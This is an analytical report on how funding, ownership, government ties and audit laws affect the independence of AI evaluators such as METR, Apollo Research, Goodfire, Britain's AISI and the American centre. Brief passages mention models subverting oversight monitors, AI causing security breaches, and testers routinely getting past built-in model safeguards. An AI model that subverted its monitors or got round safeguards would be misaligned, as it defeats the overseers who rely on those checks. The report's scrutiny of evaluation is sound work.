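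METR can sometimes evaluate a model without its developer's involvement. Its website, which hosts *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, lists its 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Those developers publish their models for anyone to download, so METR didn't need their permission, but it couldn't interview their staff or see how they had trained the models.

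Apollo asks developers to pay a market rate that doesn't depend on what it finds. Developers that profit from risky products then pay for checking them, and donors can spend their money on work that no company would fund. An evaluator paid a market rate can also hire enough people to do the work, unlike the audit firms in Gujarat whose fees didn't cover the sampling. But a fixed fee removes the reward for a mild report only on the current contract. Apollo may still hope for another contract, and the developer will decide whether it gets one.

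The two policies expose evaluators to different suspicions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and a ban on fees can't remove that concern. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against favouritism, but Sacks might reply that METR's donors want alarming findings. Knowing who funds METR can't settle the question, because a second evaluator with different donors would have to examine the same evidence, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from doing so.

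### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Most of the problems are unpublished so that developers can't train their models on the answers. OpenAI had funded the collection, but Epoch did not acknowledge this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

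Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had forbidden Epoch to disclose who was paying or that OpenAI could see much of the collection. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about these arrangements. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but only verbally. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about them.

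No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but there are innocent explanations for the gap between that score and the December result. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power in December, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. Still, anyone who read the December result without knowing about the funding would have trusted it more than it deserved.

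Epoch was a non-profit with no shareholders. The non-distribution constraint did nothing here, because nobody was taking out a profit. A single clause kept the facts from the people who relied on the benchmark. Apollo, which does have shareholders, insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so it could have disclosed an arrangement like Epoch's.

### Does ownership explain the terms?

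The auditors' publication rights in these agreements don't correspond to their type of ownership. METR and SecureBio are both non-profits, but only METR can publish about Anthropic without approval. Apollo, a for-profit company, has firmer rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic. METR's legal form hasn't changed, yet it worked under two redaction rules at Anthropic and has a third arrangement at OpenAI.

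Ownership might still affect the terms an evaluator can negotiate. METR can refuse a bad offer because donors pay its staff, whereas a company that needs revenue may have to accept a list of approved interviewees. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, and Anthropic's embedded terms partly meet that proposal. If METR got those terms because it could refuse worse ones, its ownership mattered by improving its contract. The evidence for this is thin, since METR also accepted an agreement that let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public.

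Other differences between the evaluators could explain their terms just as well as ownership. SecureBio's work concerns weapons, and its work with Anthropic is at an early stage. Goodfire's researchers need to see inside a model during training, and Transluce's may not need to interview many people. A developer probably sets terms to suit the job before it considers who owns the evaluator.

The developers also chose all six. They may have picked evaluators they expected to be reasonable, or to have trouble finding much, and an evaluator that refused the terms wouldn't appear in the table. OpenAI seems to have avoided lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz criticises the access the four were given but calls them credible partners, and METR had already shown that it would publish criticism of a developer that gave it access. But the Italian evidence on municipal auditors suggests that who chooses the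 auditor matters even when the auditors are competent and their fees are fixed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has raised a related worry that a handful of organisations might end up controlling the oversight.

Too few reports have come out to compare the evaluators by their findings. Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027. METR will eventually offer the most useful comparison, because it will have assessed two developers with the same staff, donors and methods but under different terms. Even then, a milder report on OpenAI might mean either that METR saw less or that OpenAI's models behaved better.

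## What changes when an AI evaluator takes investors or is bought?

Investors give an evaluator money to spend before it has earned it, in return for a share of its profits and of the price if someone buys it. Apollo Research accepted investment on these terms in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation (PBC). Until then it had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a project's money and extends its charitable status to the project. Apollo's grants included $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

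### Why Apollo converted

Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also argued that safety research and tools lag so far behind the risks that catching up will take a much larger organisation, which is easier to build as a public benefit corporation. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to shape it.

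A charity can meet growing demand without investors by charging for its work and hiring people with the fees. But it can't sell shares, so it may struggle to fund a product that will earn nothing for a year or two. Apollo raised its first investment to expand its product work. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo didn't disclose the amount, but said investors had offered more than it took. A separate product team now builds tools that monitor AI coding agents, while donors still pay for some of Apollo's research and its work on AI governance.

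The new company also needed the non-profit's intellectual property. Apollo hired a valuation firm and paid the non-profit the price the firm set. If the company had taken the property for nothing, investors could have profited from what donors had paid for, which the non-distribution constraint exists to prevent. But Apollo chose the valuer itself and named neither the firm nor the price in its announcement, so outsiders can't check whether the price was fair. Donors had also paid for Apollo's reputation and its relationships with developers, which a valuation of intellectual property may not cover.

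The weak point in Glaeser and Shleifer's case for non-profits is that a non-profit can later become a company. Apollo's donors at least had a warning, since Apollo said publicly in 2023 that it might become one, and it says it was open about this with the foundations that funded it.

### What a mission seat can do

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". With three seats at the time of the conversion, the board had only one mission seat. A mission director must be independent of the company and its funders, and has a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project.

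Apollo didn't say in its announcement who appoints a mission director or who can remove one. Under the law of Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, shareholders elect directors and can usually dismiss them by majority vote without giving a reason, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If Apollo kept that default, shareholders who wanted to accept a developer's offer could replace a director who objected. Anthropic, also a PBC, has a stronger arrangement. A trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders can't choose those directors.

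Even a director whom nobody could remove would have only one vote. The table assumes that every director votes, a proposal needs a majority, and the mission directors agree with each other.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Other votes they need to pass a proposal | Other votes they need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

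A mission director therefore can't block anything alone. The position is weakest with five seats, when there is still only one mission director, who needs two colleagues' votes to stop a sale. Apollo could avoid this by going straight from three seats to six, or by requiring the mission director's consent for a few decisions, such as selling the company or changing its stated purpose.

A lone director still has some influence. In Delaware, a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one objector can force a discussion. Directors can also inspect the company's records and resign publicly. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly, so his colleagues have reason to believe he might resign again. The special mandate should make it harder for shareholders to argue that he neglected their interests, but he still has only one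 vote.

Apollo's status as a public benefit corporation adds little protection for the people who rely on its reports. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for ignoring the public purpose, so a hospital that trusted a lenient report could not. If the company is unlisted, the shareholders who sue need at least 2% of the shares.

A majority of mission-minded directors may not be enough either. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) discusses the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit board removed Sam Altman. OpenAI rehired him within days and replaced most of the board after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company depended more on its staff and investors than on its directors.

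### Selling monitors to the companies it tests

Apollo wants to sell its monitoring tools, starting with companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. It is also assessing how well OpenAI could detect subversion by its own models. If OpenAI bought Apollo's monitors, Apollo would be assessing a system that included its own product.

Even a developer that hasn't bought the product could influence Apollo's judgement. Apollo might soften a report to avoid offending a possible customer. It might also overstate how much bad behaviour a developer's own monitors miss, because that finding would help to sell better monitors. An evaluator with something to sell can therefore be too mild or too alarming, and readers can't easily tell which.

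Selling a product can make an auditor more lenient even without investors. In the reporting condition, the independent charity kept reporting faults as long as R, the business it could lose, was no more than 120. Suppose it has 100 at stake in evaluation work and then sells the same developer a monitoring contract worth another 50. R is now 150, so the charity conceals the fault, even with no shareholders. With investors who feel the whole loss (d = 1), it would do so once R passed 60. Apollo took on investors and a product together, and each change makes leniency more likely.

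Apollo would depend less on any one developer if banks and software companies bought most of its monitors. It could also refuse to sell monitors to any developer it is assessing, much as American rules limit auditors' consulting. A separate product team is a weaker safeguard, since both teams have the same owners. Moody's claimed a similar separation, but its ratings still rose after it went public.

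### When an interested party buys in

Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how rivals can react when a developer buys into a company they also use. Scale prepared training data for several large developers and published rankings of their models based on tests it kept private. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, but said it had begun doing so before the deal. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave.

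Scale knew what those customers were trying to teach their models, and they presumably didn't want Meta to find out. People who relied on Scale's rankings had no contract to cancel, so they could only read the results more sceptically. Meta's large stake gave Scale a conflict of interest when it ranked Meta's models against competitors', even if nobody at Scale ever adjusted a score.

An evaluator with deep access would probably lose its other clients in the same way after being bought by a developer. If OpenAI bought an evaluator that worked inside Anthropic, Anthropic would have good reason to end the evaluator's access immediately. The public would then lose an evaluator of Anthropic, which may be worse than getting a slightly biased report.

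OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the same report, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion or working with it in some other way. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. The accounts of the offer and the refusal come from unnamed sources. Goodfire itself supplied the $1.25 billion valuation at which it raised $150 million in February.

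Goodfire reportedly turned down $5 billion because it hopes to be worth more. If so, its owners' interests happened to match the public's, because an independent Goodfire can work for several developers. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives from this reason. A company with that hope might accept a higher offer, such as $10 billion.

The prospect of a sale may also influence an evaluator's owners even if no sale ever happens. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that a developer will one day pay $5 billion for a company worth $1.25 billion. Staying on good terms with that developer is then worth $375 million to them, far more than an evaluation fee is likely to be. Pooled funding wouldn't remove this incentive, because the incentive doesn't depend on who pays for the evaluation. The evaluator's charter could forbid a sale to any developer it had assessed in the past five years,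 but investors would then pay less for its shares.

Anthropic already owns a small stake in Goodfire, from a $1 million investment in 2025 that was reportedly its first direct investment in another start-up. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will therefore give a company partly owned by Anthropic access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive material, which OpenAI evidently accepted. The stake is too small to give Anthropic control, and $1 million is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so the stake worries a rival much less than Meta's 49% stake in Scale does.

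OpenAI has also reportedly been in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits software. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* cites The Information for this. Trail of Bits has worked with OpenAI on a security programme and has also built security plug-ins for Anthropic's Claude Code. Buying it would give OpenAI skilled staff and leave other companies with one fewer independent firm to hire.

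### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where more than 200,000 companies find, evaluate and adapt AI models. The deal still needed regulatory clearance at that point, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026).

Hugging Face's founder, Clément Delangue, turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025. In June 2026 he was still reluctant to have a single dominant investor and said the company didn't need much money, according to Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026). He approached Nvidia that summer, and they finalised the deal within weeks. He said open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility. He may well be right, but an organisation whose independence depends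 on its founder's preferences can lose it when he changes his mind.

Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Huang also said that Nvidia could help improve the platform's model evaluation. Users would probably notice if Nvidia broke the promise about chips, because their software would stop working on other hardware. It would be much harder to notice if the platform's tests began to favour certain models. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, more than any other user, and it sells chips to many of the other developers. It could lose sales if a finding delayed a big customer's next model.

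### Investors' money and donors' money

The best argument for taking investors is that donors may not be able to pay for evaluation on the scale developers now need. The table shows what four organisations that test or study models raised in 2026.

| Organisation | Form | Money raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Company | $150 million in February | Investors |
| METR | Non-profit | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Donors |
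| Vals AI | Company | $40 million, announced in August | Investors |
| Epoch AI | Non-profit | About $26 million in three grants | Coefficient Giving alone |

CNBC (2026) reports that METR received only $13.6 million in all of 2024, but that its donors have since committed more in six months than investors did in the funding round of Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Donations can therefore grow quickly, at least for a well-known evaluator in a year of alarming incidents, though they might also fall quickly once the alarm fades.

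Investors have mostly funded work that someone will buy. Companies want to know which model is best at their kind of work, and developers want to understand why a training run went wrong. A public report on whether a developer is losing control of its models has no obvious customer. At Apollo, for example, investors paid for the product while donors kept paying for part of the research. Profits from the product might one day support the research, but the research would then depend on sales.

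Money may not be the main constraint. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A company can offer recruits shares, which a charity can't, and this may help it compete with what AI developers pay. But shares also give the testers who write the reports a personal reason to avoid upsetting a customer or a possible buyer.

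Neither kind of money gives an evaluator much power over a developer that can refuse to wait. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the remedy is a legal requirement for outside evaluation.

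Evaluators can also come to depend on donors, especially when they have few of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. An organisation that gets this much from one donor would have to cut many jobs if the donor stopped giving. Donors and investors also overlap. Geoff Ralston, a former head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, is on METR's list of supporters, and his fund, SAIF, invested in Apollo.

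Some donors' wealth also depends on the developers. In September a Substack author, Kevin Bass, alleged that METR's funding could be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without checking it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit. It estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that the foundation held all the shares and that he gained nothing personally.

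The link to METR is the weakest part of the allegation. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among its supporters, although it also mentions "many others" and receives money from pooled funds that may have many donors. A foundation with a large stake in Anthropic has a conflict of interest even if nobody personally profits, because it can give away more money if Anthropic does well.

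Researchers could detect Moody's favouritism because its large shareholders had to publish their holdings. Donors' stakes in private developers are harder to trace. Good Ventures' tax filing names hundreds of listed shares but groups its private investments into general categories, so Anthropic doesn't appear by name. METR's ban on money from developers' employees doesn't cover donors who own shares in a developer but don't work for one. METR could ask its largest donors to disclose such holdings and could publish the answers with each assessment. Apollo could do the same with its investors.

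## Are government evaluators of AI more independent?

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models before developers release them. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has investors who might sell it to a developer or a large donor who might withdraw funding. But both depend on developers for access to the models, and both answer to politicians who want AI companies to succeed.

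Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, which began the same year under the same name, is a unit of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

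| | AISI, Britain | CAISSI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Science and technology department | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million, before a further £120 million announced in October | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |
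| Who decides what to publish | The institute, within a department that ministers run | The centre, until officials reportedly told it in June to pause its reports on models |

The British figure comes from two comparisons. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of the loan, which gives CAISI about $15 million this year. It says Britain's AISI gets almost six times as much. METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months, roughly what Congress would give CAISI in seven years.

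### Testing without a fee

A public evaluator doesn't lose income when it reports a fault, and AISI seems to report faults. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. However, developers write these documents, so they decide how much readers learn about each fault.

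AISI has sometimes left company names out of its reports. In May 2024 it published tests of five models without saying which companies had made them. Simple attempts to get past the safeguards worked on all five. Criticising OpenAI and Anthropic also carries relatively little political risk for a British minister, because they are American companies. A harsh report on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a better test of AISI's independence.

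The government also receives support from AI developers. The autumn Budget included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to prepare for future pandemics. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model credits and access. The lab is separate from AISI, and nothing suggests that the gift has changed any of AISI's reports. But a minister who has announced the lab has a reason to stay on good terms with the two companies whose models AISI tests most visibly.

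Industry has asked for better-funded public evaluators. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, lobbied for the extra £120 million that AISI received, and OpenAI urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money. Developers might want this because government testers find faults for free. They may also hope that voluntary testing will make a binding law seem unnecessary. They evidently don't expect a larger institute to hurt them much.

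### What security clearance adds

To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which advice would be useful, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, claims that for this reason only governments can run national security evaluations. This is a little too strong, since SecureBio, a charity, reviews the biological part of Anthropic's risk assessments. But SecureBio presumably can't compare a model's answers with what an intelligence agency knows about a particular group.

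AISI has close links with the people who hold such secrets. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, where they had been a chief AI officer. In the United States, the agencies that hold the secrets are mostly outside NIST, whose Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has a mandate to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to need review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

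When a government evaluation is secret, the hospitals and insurers that rely on it can't read it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a matter of executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report could include instructions for causing harm. But a government can give the same reason when it withholds a report to protect a favoured company, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

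### Powers that neither institute has

Governments can pass laws that compel developers to open their systems, which no charity or company can do. Neither government has given its institute the power to require this access.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the promise has not yet been kept. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider forcing developers to allow tests before release if that seemed the right mechanism, according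 to ITPro's *Reports*.

Until then, AISI depends on developers' goodwill. *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports its director's explanation in March 2025 that developers share unreleased models because they want to know about any dangers in them. But this motive doesn't cover every model. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) describes a 2024 parliamentary report. By then, AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

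The access a developer grants can also be of little use if the developer later changes the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so testers may examine one version while the public gets another. If AISI tested a model in March and the developer retrained it in April to refuse fewer requests, AISI's report would accurately describe only the March version, which nobody would be using.

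Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", and said only the United States had it too. A minister who is proud of this access has reason to worry about losing it, and that worry can matter even if no developer threatens to withdraw it.

American developers have less freedom to refuse government testing, even though the June order describes its reviews as voluntary. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before other partners get it, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. But that month the government restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that both companies then limited new models to customers whom the government had approved. A company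 that has seen the government restrict a rival's model will probably not refuse government testers.

CAISI had little say in how the government used this power. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government has to act on the centre's findings.

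### The American centre's reports

In November 2024 the American and British institutes jointly reported that testers could routinely get past the built-in safeguards they examined in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A public evaluator could therefore publish an unflattering result about a domestic developer, at least under the Biden administration. In September 2025, under Trump, CAISI disclosed security flaws it had found in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI had fixed by then.

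That same month CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones and found DeepSeek's worse on performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. The measurements may still have been sound, and people choosing a model would want to know about weak security in a Chinese one. But Lutnick's use of a technical report to promote American products is a problem.

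In early June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a senator from the president's party, wrote to two White House officials about the pause on 26 June. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

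The centre hasn't stopped publishing entirely. NIST has issued guidance from it, under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. NIST's page for the centre also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported pause. The public can therefore read the centre's assessment of a Chinese model, while its reports on new American models have stopped.

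There is an innocent explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, whereas American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence, and the pause may only have been meant to last until the new review process was running. But the centre's mandate also suggests a less innocent explanation. It must evaluate "adversary" systems for hidden malicious behaviour, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. If it found that an American model was easier to hijack than a Chinese one, publishing the result would serve American users but undermine the rest of the mandate.

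### Ministers with other plans for AI

The American centre is also meant to be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It helps federal agencies test AI they might buy, under an agreement with the General Services Administration. NIST describes one of the centre's initiatives as ensuring that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence". Good testing helps people adopt a technology sensibly, but when a centre has this job, its staff may still see a frightening report as a failure.

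In Britain, the department that runs AISI also seeks partnerships and investment from AI developers. On 14 February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using the company's models in public services, and in July it signed one with OpenAI that also covered investment in data centres. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies spending on AI security partly on the grounds that it "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". A report that one of the companies building there couldn't control its models would presumably reduce investors' confidence.

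Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name on the same February day, seven months after Labour took office. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it described as a turn towards military uses of models that have security weaknesses. The change shows that a minister can redefine what a public evaluator looks for without passing a law. AISI kept most of its work on the gravest risks, so the change mainly affected which harms, such as bias, it left to others.

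American officials have interfered more directly. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. That month's agreements allowed tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

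In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften the findings to please the industry. Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and they have a point, since it had little of either in the Commerce Department. Its place inside NIST, an agency with a long technical tradition, also did not prevent the order to stop publishing.

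### Staff from the companies they test

Few people can test the most capable models, and many of those who can have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, came from OpenAI too. Staff also leave government for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

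Officials who used to work for AI developers know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, which is a large advantage. But they may also think like their former colleagues, or avoid offending a future employer. Burns's removal shows a different danger, that a government can use an official's background as a reason to dismiss someone it distrusts. A rule making all officials wait a year before joining a developer would treat them equally, but it would make recruitment harder for a body that can't match the industry's pay.

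### When a minister wants bad news

Political pressure doesn't always discourage government evaluators from speaking out. In November 2026, AISI's directors warned the prime minister about AI systems that improve themselves (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it. He wants the G20 economies to agree on AI rules in 2027, when Britain hosts their summit.

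The letter criticises the state of the whole industry, which a body afraid of developers might have avoided. But it also helped the prime minister argue for his plan, so its publication doesn't show that he would publish something inconvenient. The directors did say they were "highly uncertain", which is some evidence that they weren't writing what they were told to.

Under the reporting condition, much depends on the politician. In another invented example, a public evaluator's staff value their mission at 40, and the evaluator faces the same expected penalty of 20 for concealing a fault or inventing one. It would lose 50 if a developer withdrew access, and its managers feel the whole loss.

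| The minister | What the evaluator would lose by offending the developer | Real fault | No fault, but a frightening report would be worth 40 to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50 | 60 against 50: reports | 40 against 70: stays honest |
| Wants quiet, and would punish bad news by 40 | 90 | 60 against 90: conceals | 40 against 110: stays honest |
| Wants alarm, and would reward it by 40 | 10 | 60 against 10: reports | 40 against 30: exaggerates |

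Government evaluators do not depend on developers for fees, but they still depend on them for access. They also face pressure from ministers, who can push in either direction and may be out of office within a year. In Britain, the dependence on access looks like the larger problem, because AISI cannot compel developers to grant it and its findings still reach the public. In the United States, politics matters more, because developers have reason to fear the government and officials have already stopped the centre's reports.

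The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write the American centre, CAISI, into law and raise its funding to $20 million, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. But the administration silenced CAISI without abolishing it, so the bill would protect the centre's reports only if it also required the centre to publish them.

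## Do rules for AI auditors govern their ownership or their contracts?

California and Illinois passed laws on outside audits of AI developers in 2026, and members of Congress proposed a federal one. None of these texts limits the work to charities or public bodies. Their ownership rules are mostly meant to keep a developer and its auditor from having a stake in each other. They regulate the contract in more detail, especially fees and access. But they all let the developer choose its own auditor, even though evidence from other trades suggests that this choice matters a lot.

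### California's two laws

CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. SB 813 lets California designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An auditor can be "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation", so a charity has no advantage over a company.

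The agency must consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the developer it assesses. This rule covers control, so it would stop a developer from using its own subsidiary. It might not stop a developer from buying a large non-voting stake in an IVO, like the one Meta bought in Scale AI, though the agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement. The contract rule is clearer. An IVO may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the results.

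Nobody has to hire an IVO. Under the law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused. In the first draft, certification was a defence against such claims, and in a later one it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Developers might have paid extra for an auditor sure to grant such a powerful certificate. The final version reduces this temptation, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

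AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down an audit if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. Auditors also can't evaluate systems that they designed or operated for the auditee, and testers can't negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred testers from taking a job with the auditee for twelve months after the audit.

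The registration form asks for an auditor's name, certifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words, but not for its owners. The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must describe any serious gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, which would let someone check their work later.

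Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. State laws already limit who may own accounting firms, so these firms will probably be the only auditors on the register with an ownership rule.

### Illinois audits the developer's own promises

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, developers of the most capable models must hire an outside auditor every year if their revenue is above $500 million.

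The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes an ownership rule. A developer can't hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act sets no minimum size for that interest, so even a tiny shareholding would probably disqualify an auditor. It doesn't define "financial interest", though, and it isn't clear whether a joint business or a gift of computing would count. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

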